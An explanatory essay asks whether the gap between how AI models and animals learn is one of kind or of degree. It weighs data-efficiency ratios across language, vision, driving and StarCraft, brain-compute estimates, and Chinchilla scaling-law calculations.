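# Is the gap between AI learning and animal learning one of kind or of degree?

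## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. The idea came from neuroscience. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such cells could carry out simple calculations. Brains and artificial networks both learn by changing the strength of their connections, but they need very different amounts of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person encounters some 200 million words by adulthood, while the largest language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

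Some researchers conclude from this difference that brains learn in a different way, which more data and computing power will not reproduce. Others attribute it to unequal starting points, networks that are still smaller than a brain, and unfinished engineering. The two sides often talk past each other, partly because "a different way" can mean several things, and partly because someone can believe that brains learn differently without believing that this limits AI.

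### How a current model learns

The dispute is mainly about large language models, which power chatbots and coding agents. These models are first trained to predict text. The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and the training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. Bhatia writes each solved puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: the fifteen tiles, the empty square, and a full stop for "solved". The first 16 symbols give the starting board, and the rest list which tile moves at each step. A network that reliably predicts the next symbol in the list of moves is therefore producing the next move of a solution.

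The predictions improve through gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each of the network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) in the direction that reduces a measured error. In next-word training the error is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct token, so the error is 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. Each weight *w* then becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope (how fast the error changes as that weight changes), and η is a small step size.

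A large model has far too many weights to test one at a time, so an algorithm called backpropagation computes, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to the error. In a chain of two connections, for example, an input of 2 passes through a weight *w*₁ = 0.5 and then a weight *w*₂ = 3, so the output is 3. If the right answer is 5 and the error is half the square of the miss, the error is 2. The algorithm starts at the output, where the slope of the error is 3 − 5 = −2. The signal that reached *w*₂ was 1, so the slope for *w*₂ is −2 × 1 = −2. To reach *w*₁, the algorithm multiplies the −2 at the output by *w*₂, which gives −6, and then by the input of 2, which gives −12. A step size of 0.01 moves *w*₁ to 0.62 and *w*₂ to 3.02, and the output rises to about 3.74. The correction to *w*₁ depended on the value of *w*₂, which is trivial to arrange on a chip but much harder to imagine in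 a brain.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model using rewards. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described the usual procedure to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). The model gets a problem, takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps, and produces a solution. The trainers' software grades the solution, and that grade becomes the training signal for every step. Gradient descent still adjusts the weights, so reinforcement learning in these systems changes the source of the error signal but not the underlying way connections are changed.

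After the developer releases the model, its weights stay fixed. The model can still adapt to material in its current input, which is called in-context learning. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models (Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2) are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. But unless someone saves the model's notes or retrains it, the next session starts from the same weights, with nothing carried over from the last.

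### How an animal learns

Throughout its life, an animal acts, something happens, and its synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) change in response. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who received the 2024 Turing Award, described this to Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), as a stream of sensation, action and reward. On Sutton's account, the animal's knowledge is also about this stream, because it consists of predictions about what will follow from an action. What happens in the next few seconds shows whether a prediction was right, so the animal can correct itself without a teacher to supply the answer.

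People can also learn before they see the final outcome. A teenager driving for the first time senses at once how badly the drive is going. Sutskever attributes this to a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going that lets a learner adjust early. Infants also choose what to learn. Sutton told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that a baby works on one small problem until it stops learning anything new from it, gets bored, and moves to another.

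### What "substrate" can mean

People who think the difference is one of kind often say it lies in the learning substrate. Taken broadly, the substrate is everything that does the learning apart from data and computing power, which includes at least three separate things.

The narrowest point of comparison is the learning rule, the procedure that decides how each connection changes after an experience. Gradient descent with backpropagation is a learning rule. The brain's learning rule is unknown. In his November 2025 post *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, writes the comparison as "SGD vs. ???", where SGD is the common form of gradient descent.

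The learning rule is part of a wider learning system, which also includes the structure an animal has at birth, drives such as hunger and curiosity, and memory. Sutton's design for an agent describes such a system. It consists of a policy that picks actions, a value function, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model that predicts what each action will lead to. Engineers could train all four by gradient descent. A learner can therefore have an adequate learning rule and still lack something important elsewhere in the system.

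The last of these is the physical medium, the material in which the learning happens, such as living tissue or digital chips. It is easily confused with the others. Karpathy's post, for example, contrasts the "computational substrate" of transformers with that of brain tissue, but a transformer is a network design that could in principle run on many materials.

Evidence for a difference in one of these senses is weak evidence for the others. Karpathy likes the example of a newborn zebra that runs after its mother within minutes. The zebra plainly has a lot of structure built in, but that leaves open how its synapses change afterwards. The same applies to energy use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Sutton told 金 that conventional computers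 waste power by moving data back and forth between memory and processor. He may well be right, but a chip that wasted no power could run today's algorithms on today's data, and they would need exactly as many examples as before.

### From a difference to a limit

The claim also comes in different strengths. The weakest version, which could be called the difference claim, is that AI and animals learn differently, and nearly everyone accepts this in some sense. A stronger version, the data claim, is that the difference makes machines need more data than animals, by a factor that scale cannot remove. The strongest, the ceiling claim, is that the difference prevents machines from ever acquiring some abilities.

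A difference in mechanism can be real but minor, affecting only how much time and computing power training takes. Sutskever thinks good value functions would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but adds that anything a trainer can do with them can also be done without them, only more slowly.

Learning curves, which plot a learner's error against the amount of data it has seen, make the stronger versions of the claim easier to tell apart. The figures below are invented. In the first two columns of errors, each hundredfold increase in data cuts the error to a quarter.

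| Examples seen | Animal-like learner | Shifted curve | Curve that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 16% | 64% | 64% |
| 100 thousand | 4% | 16% | 24% |
| 10 million | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| 1 billion | 0.25% | 1% | 11% |

All three curves fit the formula error = *F* + (*A*/*D*)^α, where *D* is the number of examples and α sets how steeply the error falls. Raising *A* shifts the curve. The shifted learner needs a hundred times as much data as the animal to reach a given error, but it can reach any error the animal can. Raising *F*, the floor, makes the curve level off. In the last column *F* is 10%, so no number of examples will bring the learner's error below 10%.

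A quantitative gap would close with more data, parameters or computing power, or with ordinary improvements to the same methods. A qualitative gap would remain however far those methods were taken, because the learning substrate lacks something. The levelling curve shows a qualitative gap in skill. The shifted curve is harder to classify. Its gap in skill is quantitative, since enough data closes it. But its gap in sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill) is qualitative if larger networks and better training don't reduce the factor of a hundred. The data-cost claim asserts that they don't.

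Early in training the curves look similar. At 100 thousand examples the slower learners are at 16% and 24%, so someone with noisy measurements could mistake one for the other. A shift can also act as a ceiling when data run out. If there are only 10 million examples of some skill, the shifted learner stops at 4%, even if it might have improved with more.

### Karpathy, Sutton and Sutskever

Karpathy's version is the mildest. He calls language models "ghosts" rather than animals. In *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), he told Patel that evolution made animals, whereas engineers make language models by having them imitate what people have put on the internet, so the two start from different points in the space of possible minds. In the earlier post that introduced the ghosts, which MarketNews reproduces, he calls this first stage of training "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting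 from nothing. Lei Hua, who has traced the term's history, quotes Karpathy's suggestion that ghosts may stand to animals as planes stand to birds. Since planes and birds both fly, the comparison supports the difference claim but no stronger one.

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy lists differences in medium, algorithm and present-day implementation, but he ranks optimisation pressure above them all because it "dictates asymptotics", meaning where the process ends up in the long run. An animal that fails at any one of many tasks may die. A language model that miscounts the letters in a word faces almost no penalty, and commercial selection favours models that solve the set problem and please the user. This is a serious point, but it concerns the purpose of the learning, and engineers could change that pressure, at least partly, without giving up gradient descent. Karpathy himself thinks language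 models, which he calls ghosts, can become more animal-like over time.

Sutton goes further. He objects that language models learn from examples of what a person did in some situation, and says nothing in nature learns this way. Animals learn from consequences, without ever being given a list of correct actions, and "squirrels don't go to school". He argues that a model trained on text can predict what a person would say, but has no goal in the world and gets no feedback on whether it was right. Patel counters that children imitate their elders, and that nobody could work out Arctic seal hunting alone. Sutton accepts the example but calls such learning a small addition to trial and error.

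Sutton also criticizes the learning rule, saying "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well." He says nothing in the algorithm favours a solution that carries over to new situations when many solutions fit the training data, so researchers tinker until they find one by chance. Patel pointed to models that had moved from simple sums to olympiad mathematics. Sutton replied that such problems may have only one workable solution, and that nobody knows what these models were trained on. That is a fair reply, but it also makes his claim hard to test on any large model.

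By July 2026 Sutton was close to the ceiling claim. In a speech reported by 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父*, he said that training on human data had hit its limit and could not generate new knowledge. He also cited AlphaGo and AlphaProof, which play Go and prove theorems, as evidence that machines can learn from experience, so the ceiling he has in mind applies to human data and not to artificial networks. Current models already learn from both human data and experience. When Patel asked why experience could not build on a language model, Sutton replied that, historically, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it and lose to those who do not. He admitted that he was speculating about the reason. His remedy still uses backpropagation. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and considers their tendency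 to lose old skills while learning new ones "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop.

Sutton and Karpathy also disagree about how animals learn. Sutton thinks trial and error is the foundation of animal intelligence. Karpathy thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing on schedule, and that people use reinforcement mainly for motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop. Since both are prominent advocates of a difference between AI and animal learning, their disagreement makes it risky to infer from animals what machines lack.

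Sutskever starts with performance, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He says models are like the first student, but more extreme.

Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people an enormous head start in vision and movement, which could explain why they learn to drive so quickly. But their distant ancestors didn't write code or do algebra. If people learn those quickly and reliably as well, he reasons, they may "have just better machine learning, period". However, mathematics could draw on older abilities such as spatial sense, in which case evolution would still explain part of the advantage. Sutskever thinks machines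 could learn this well too, since people prove that such learning is possible. He says he has ideas about the principle behind it, but declined to share them. His one reservation is that nerve cells may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make the task harder. He expects that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything.

Patel's own essay explicitly claims that AI models need far more data to learn than people do. He argues that making current models larger cannot close the gap and that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". He does not conclude that this limits what AI can achieve, noting that a company can afford to train very wastefully if it spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

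### The case that they are the same class of learner

The opposing view is that brains and deep networks (those with many layers) work on the same principles. Both consist of huge numbers of simple connected units, and some kind of feedback tunes the connections until they form useful circuits. On this view the precise learning rule matters little, because a brain and an artificial network given the same task and the same wiring plan would develop much the same low-level circuits. The interesting differences would then be the wiring plan, how stable learning is, and the brain's size. Even Karpathy lends this view some support. He told Patel that the transformer, the network design behind language models, reminds him of a piece of cortical tissue because it will learn patterns in audio, video or text.

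People who hold this view tend to think that comparing how much data each needs is unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, in addition to what evolution provided. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all of this from the driving data. Not everyone who believes in scale finds this explanation sufficient. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern considers the scaling-centred picture broadly correct and language models by far the most human-like software yet, but still lists their need for so much data among the anomalies that have no good answer.

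The driving example is also untested. Nobody has taken a general learning algorithm, trained it on the equivalent of a childhood in videos, games and books, and then taught it to drive a real car in thirty hours. Defenders reply that a network capable of this would probably be too big for a car's computer, and some concede that a few algorithmic ideas are missing too. How much this concession weakens their case depends on whether those ideas would refine gradient-based training or replace it.

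## How much more data does AI need than an animal or a person?

The most commonly quoted ratio compares words. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years of sixteen-hour days is about 105,000 waking hours, which gives the figure of roughly 200 million words by adulthood. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, 160,000 times as many. A token is on average a little shorter than a word, so the ratio in words is perhaps a quarter lower, but that difference is too small to affect the arguments on either side.

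The human figure could be off by more than that. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimated that a child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, and that someone who also reads a great deal may reach 400 million words by age 20. A child who hears little speech and never learns to read may have encountered only 30 million by that age. Dividing the size of DeepSeek's corpus by those bounds gives ratios from 80,000 to about a million. Frank's own estimate of the gap was lower, at three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), partly because the comparison included OpenAI's GPT-3, which had trained on only 500 billion tokens. Training corpora have grown since then.

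Frank also points out that a child at the bottom of the range can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. If children can do this despite a tenfold difference in language, the number of words they hear probably doesn't limit this ability.

A more basic problem with the ratio is that the two learners end up with different skills. A fair comparison of sample efficiency needs a fixed level of skill, and a model trained on 32 trillion tokens can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on tax law and organic chemistry. Language models had overtaken people by 2022 at predicting the next token, the task they are trained on, according to a LessWrong essay which argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A better measurement would find the smallest corpus that gives a machine the language skills of one ordinary adult. That corpus is surely smaller than 32 trillion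 tokens, but dividing the model's total by a person's doesn't show how much smaller.

Frank adds that psychologists test children on simple tasks with plenty of help, while engineers test models on hard ones. He expects a gap to remain even when the tests are comparable, because adults can pass most language model tests despite having seen far less text than the models have.

### Adding what a child sees

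Children also get a great deal of information that isn't language. A two-year-old learns most of what "cup" means by seeing and handling cups, and learns the word later. A model trained only on text has to infer the meaning from the words that appear around "cup".

The AI researcher Yann LeCun tried to put a number on this in 2024. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second and by 16,000 waking hours, and got 1.15 petabytes by the age of four, about 57 times the 20 terabytes in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The LessWrong essay reworks this with less generous assumptions. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second, where LeCun had assumed 80. Each eye has about a million fibres, but the two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps a fifth. By age 12 a child has been awake for about 2 × 10⁸ seconds.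 The visual total is then

10⁶ fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The essay's estimate for text uses a corpus of 4 × 10¹³ tokens, about the largest disclosed by any developer of an open model. A token has about four characters, and each character carries about one bit of information that a good predictor couldn't have guessed from the preceding text. At four bits per token, the corpus contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model, and according to the essay, the other senses might double that.

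This calculation reverses the ratio of 160,000, so that the child receives more data than the machine. However, it uses a looser count for the child. It counts only the information in text that a reader couldn't have predicted, but nearly everything the retina sends, including an afternoon of the same classroom wall. The retina does remove some repetition, but it can't remove the similarity between one day and the next, as the essay acknowledges. If only one visual bit in fifteen were new to the child, the two totals would be equal. A fair count would also include the images and video that models train on.

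Patel gets a very different answer by counting in tokens. He puts all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean the machine takes in somewhere between 30 and 3,000 times as much data. A hundred billion tokens over eighteen years is about 260 per waking second, or roughly 1,000 bits at four bits each, while the retina sends 12 million bits per second. Patel's figure is therefore closer to a summary of the scene, while the essay's is closer to the raw signal. Which is the right measure of "data" depends on how much of the signal a brain can learn from, which nobody knows.

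### Blind and deafblind people

One way around this uncertainty is to look at people who never receive most of the sensory stream. Patel observes that blind and deaf people may lack skills tied to the missing sense, but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects future AI to resemble the brain more closely, makes the same argument in reply to the LessWrong essay. He estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%, though he warns that he hasn't double-checked and that the method of counting is controversial.

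Taking those shares at face value, a child born deafblind receives at most about 1.2 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, a thirteenth of the text corpus. Losing that much sensation doesn't ruin a person's intelligence, as it should if intelligence came from the sheer quantity of sensation. Language doesn't seem to make up the difference. Patel notes that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words.

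This is a good argument, and it seriously weakens any explanation based on the volume of visual data. The exact figure is less certain, because Byrnes's shares and the essay's guess that the other senses might double the total cannot both be right. The guess implies that those senses carry about as much data as vision, in which case a blind child still receives more bits than the corpus holds.

The bit count also leaves out the fact that deafblind children touch things, move around, and have other people who respond to them. A child who lets go of a cup finds out what happens next, and can do it again to check. Frank lists this kind of interaction among the possible reasons for human efficiency, along with the simplified speech that adults use with children. The blind and deafblind cases show that a learner can do without large amounts of data, but not that it can do without acting on the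 world.

### The driving lesson

Driving gives an even larger raw ratio than language. Patel assumes a teenager practices for about 20 hours, which is 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the company's total at over 200 million miles as of August. By the end of October, Alphabet's chief executive had put it above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). That is 500,000 times the teenager's practice. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles while supervising its self-driving software, which is about 17 million times the teenager's practice.

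These are odd numbers to compare, however. Waymo's cars drove the 300 million miles with nobody at the wheel, so they could already drive when they started. A fleet's mileage reflects how much a company has used its system as well as how much driving the system needed in order to learn. It also leaves out some of the training, since Waymo trains its software on billions of further miles in a simulator. The resulting skill differs too. Waymo reports that its cars are already making roads safer in the cities it serves, which is probably not true of a child with 20 hours' practice. On the other hand, a forum post, *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, cautions that if a company keeps its cars to safer areas, comparing them with people who drive everywhere makes the cars look better than they are.

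The obvious correction is to add the sixteen years before the first lesson to the human total. At sixteen waking hours a day, they come to about 93,000 hours. At the same 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 300 million miles take 10 million hours, or about 100 times as much, and Tesla's 10 billion miles take 333 million hours, or about 3,600 times as much. Patel says that the gap is still at least three to four orders of magnitude after this correction, which holds for Tesla's fleet but not for Waymo's road miles. The correction is also very generous to AI, because it counts every waking hour of childhood as preparation for driving.

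Part of the remaining gap may come from the size of the computer. A self-driving car's software has to run on a computer inside the car, and Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters (or weights) at four bits each. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses. If we crudely count each synapse as one parameter, the driver's network is more than 4,000 times larger than the car's, and larger networks generally learn more from each example. According to the LessWrong essay, this is probably a dominant reason self-driving systems need so much data.

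Its author gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. The network would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's hardware. Two years of driving around the clock is 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times the teenager's hours on the road but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life. If the forecast is right and childhood counts as training, the algorithm would need no more hours of experience than the teenager to learn to drive.

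Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons alone with the fleet's mileage, but he doesn't believe that memory in the car is what keeps a machine from learning to drive the way a teenager does. The 60% and Byrnes's confidence are both guesses, and the raw mileage gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

### StarCraft

We can count practice more exactly in a computer game. AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind, reached Grandmaster, the top rank in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. It began by imitating 971,000 games between people, which amounts to 18 years of nonstop play at about ten minutes a game.

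AlphaStar then practised against versions of itself. The LessWrong essay calculates how much it practised from details in AlphaStar's paper. Twelve training setups ran side by side for 44 days, each producing about 25,000 new steps a second, and each step covered about 0.369 seconds of game time. Multiplying these gives 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 13,300 years. Another forum post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, gives 60,000 years. A person can become competitive in well under a year of play, so even on the lower estimate, the raw ratio of AlphaStar's playing time to a person's is at least 13,300 to 1.

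Counting a person's earlier life as training narrows the gap for StarCraft, as it did for driving, but this ratio holds up better than the other raw ratios. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 13 years in total. Even if every minute of that counted as StarCraft training, AlphaStar would still have used 1,000 times as much.

AlphaStar's self-play matches count as data, along with the 18 years of human games, because it played them in the actual game and received the true result of each, as a human player does online. Counting only the human games, and treating self-play as computation, would bring the two learners almost level. Byrnes would count imagined practice too. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games from 40 million games against itself. Even if someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, he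 would still regard 40 million as the important number. When a person replays a chess game mentally, they stop attending to the world, so the rehearsal takes up waking time that could have gone to new experience.

Sample efficiency matters more for some purposes than for others. A company with a fast simulator and few human records only has to pay for the electricity used by 13,300 years of self-play, but that figure is most of the evidence on whether AlphaStar learns as people do.

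### One more skill

All of these corrections rely on something that happened before the lesson. Patel makes an argument that is meant to hold even if we accept them. If the trillions of tokens only bring a model up to where evolution and childhood leave an adult, the model should then need about as little data as the adult to learn its *next* skill, but Patel says it needs more.

Patel's evidence is the industry that sells expert examples to AI developers. Specialists convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers write realistic filings for company mergers, and consultants draft template market research. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. An educated person, Patel says, doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. The model then attempts each problem hundreds or thousands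 of times during reinforcement learning, while a student might try a textbook exercise once or twice.

Robots also need far more data than people do. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have recorded millions of hours of people demonstrating tasks this way, and still can't get robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves. Limited computing power is a weaker explanation here than it is for cars, which carry small computers, because a large computer nearby could run an arm bolted to a bench.

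Yet a trained model sometimes learns something new from a single document. The LessWrong essay gives the example of an unfamiliar API (the set of commands through which one program uses another), which a leading model can use correctly after reading the documentation once. The model can often pick up an invented notation from one example, and it adopts a codebase's conventions within a session. In these cases it needs no more material than a competent programmer would.

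The two sides are describing different kinds of learning. The API case is in-context learning. A programmer who reads the documentation on Monday still knows most of it on Friday, but the model usually has to read it again. Patel's experts supply material for weight learning, in which training changes the model's weights. This is closer to how a person acquires a lasting skill.

Patel's evidence also has a weakness, because it shows how many examples companies buy, not how few they could manage with. A developer with millions of customers will pay for a hundredth expert if that removes a rare mistake, whereas a new office worker is never expected to format a million files. A proper test would fix the level of skill and count the examples each learner needed to reach it. But the same companies have every reason to use a page of instructions when that is good enough, and they still spend billions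 of dollars a year on examples, which suggests that instructions aren't enough for many jobs.

### Computing power

Perhaps brains need less data because they do more computing with it. Checking this requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and the most thorough is in Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Carlsmith measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. He starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumes that each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals across synapses each second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

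At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a human brain does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first twenty years (6.3 × 10⁸ seconds). The largest training run known to the research institute Epoch AI, that of Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 800 times as much. A forum estimate in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts some 2026 models at 1.3 × 10²⁷, or 2,000 times as much. The human total leaves out evolution, and both AI figures leave out preliminary experiments, as training figures generally do according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

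The comparison depends heavily on where the brain falls in Carlsmith's range. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, training Grok 4 took only 8 times as much computing as a young adult's brain has done. At 10¹³, it took 80,000 times as much. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. At that rate, a young adult's brain would have done over a thousand times more computing than any known training run. He is also estimating how much computing would be enough for the brain's tasks, which isn't quite the same as how much the brain does.

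If the central estimate is about right, the largest models use more computation than a person as well as more words. In that case the brain isn't just making up for fewer words with more computation, so the gap is harder to explain away than a difference in word count alone. But this doesn't yet point to a better learning rule. The person may have started with a better prior (what a learner already assumes or represents before it meets a task), which neither the word count nor the computation estimate includes, and the model has learned far more facts. Someone who accepts the essay's figure for the retina would also deny that the model used more data than the person.

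The brain also has far more computing available for each word it meets than a language model uses for each token in training. DeepSeek's larger V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on any one token, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so 32 trillion tokens require about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3 × 10¹¹ per token. The brain's 6 × 10²³ FLOP, divided by 200 million words, is 3 × 10¹⁵ per word, which is 10,000 times more. Most of that goes to seeing, moving and everything else a brain does besides language. Still, machines might need less data if they did more computation on each example, and according to the LessWrong essay, most future savings in data will probably require this.

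The amount of training an AI needs isn't fixed either. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek's base model, the version before any reinforcement learning, with about a fiftieth of the computation. That is roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of the central estimate for a human upbringing. Less computation doesn't necessarily mean less text, but if one company can cut the ratio of AI to human computation fiftyfold, that ratio is probably not a fundamental limit.

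The ratios below divide the machine's total by the person's, so a figure under 1 means that the person used more.

| Comparison | Raw ratio | What is left after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Words by adulthood | 160,000 | 80,000 to 1 million, depending on the childhood; an unknown amount less for equal skill |
| Text against all sensory experience | 160,000, counting words only | About 1/15 in bits from the retina; 30 to 3,000 in Patel's tokens; at least 13 for a deafblind child on Byrnes's shares |
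| Driving, Waymo's road miles | 500,000 | About 100, counting all waking life; less if the car's small computer is to blame |
| Driving, Tesla's fleet | 17 million | About 3,600, with the same allowance for the computer |
| StarCraft | At least 13,300 | About 1,000, counting all waking life |
| Attempts per problem when learning a new skill | Hundreds to thousands | About 1 where a document in context is enough; unmeasured for lasting skills |
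| Computation by age 20 | 800 for Grok 4 | 8 to 80,000 across Carlsmith's main range; about 15 for DeepSeek's larger V4 model and 0.3 for Magic's match of it, at the central estimate |

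## Would larger models or better training recipes close the gap?

Even after generous corrections, machines seem to need more data than people to learn some skills. Developers could try to close this gap with larger networks, which generally learn more from each example, or with a training recipe that gets more out of the same data. Both approaches keep gradient descent, so if either worked, the gap would have been one of degree.

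### The Chinchilla formula

Researchers describe the trade between size and data with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built with it:

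*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, the average of −log *p* over text the model hasn't seen. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *A*/*N*^α is the part of the loss that comes from the network being too small, and *B*/*D*^β is the part that comes from too little text. *E* is the loss that would remain if both size and data were infinite. *A*, *B*, *E* and the exponents α and β are constants the team fitted to its training runs.

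Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from the paper's charts and found that the published constants fitted them badly. Their corrected formula is

*L* = 1.817 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366.

The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974.

Most of *E* probably reflects unpredictability in the text rather than a limit on what models can learn, since nobody can reliably guess the next word after "My sister's name is". But a fit of this kind can't separate true unpredictability from patterns that the network is unable to pick up, so it can't show whether any such patterns exist.

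### An infinitely large model

Patel uses the formula to argue that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data to reach the same loss. He is answering a popular defence of scale, which is that models ten or a hundred times larger might match human sample efficiency. That defence compares the brain's synapses, of which there are at least 100 trillion, with the parameters of the largest models, which Patel puts at roughly 5 trillion.

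The derivation starts from a model that makes the best use of its computing budget. Training costs roughly 6*ND* operations, so on a fixed budget a network that is 1% larger has to train on 1% less text. The extra size lowers the first term by α percent of its value, and the missing text raises the second by β percent of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel:

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

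The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can be as large as both terms were together. If it trains on *D*′ tokens, it matches the original loss when

*B*/*D*′^β = (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β, which gives *D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to 8.5. With the corrected exponents it comes to 7.1, and a network thirty times larger would already reach 4.5. The brain is roughly thirty times larger than a model of 5 trillion parameters.

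Patel says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and he is right for a model at the best split. If the two exponents were equal, the saving would be 2^(1/β), which would reach a thousand only if β fell to about 0.1. Both estimates of β are well above that.

But developers usually train their models well past the best split. They pay for training once but for running the model every day, so they prefer a smaller network trained on more text than the formula recommends. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the excess at up to 100 times. The extra text shrinks the model's data term, so most of its remaining reducible loss comes from its small size. Making the model infinitely large would therefore save much more data. With the original exponents and a hundredfold excess, the size term is three times the data term, and the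 model would need less data by a factor of (1 + 3)^(1/0.28), or about 140.

| Tokens per parameter, relative to the best split | Data saved by an infinite model, original exponents | Corrected exponents | What is left of the 160,000 ratio in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 8.5 times | 7.1 times | 19,000 to 22,000 |
| 10 times | 29 times | 29 times | About 5,500 |
| 100 times | 140 times | 180 times | 900 to 1,100 |

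Much of the larger saving comes from reversing the developers' decision to train a small network on a lot of text. But that decision also helped produce the ratio of 160,000, so it belongs in the comparison.

Which row applies to a real model depends on how we count its parameters. The best split is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. If we count only the 49 billion parameters used on any one token, the figure is about 650, and the saving rises to between 60 and 70 times. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to networks that use every parameter on every token, so we can't use it to decide which count is right.

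Patel compares the saving with a human lead of thousands to millions. A more serious problem with this comparison is that the saving is measured at a fixed loss, while the human lead isn't, because no person ever reaches the loss of a large language model. As Gwern points out, even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, appears to beat people at predicting the next token, though it is far worse than they are at almost everything else. So the formula can't show how much text an infinitely large model would need to become as *capable* as an adult.

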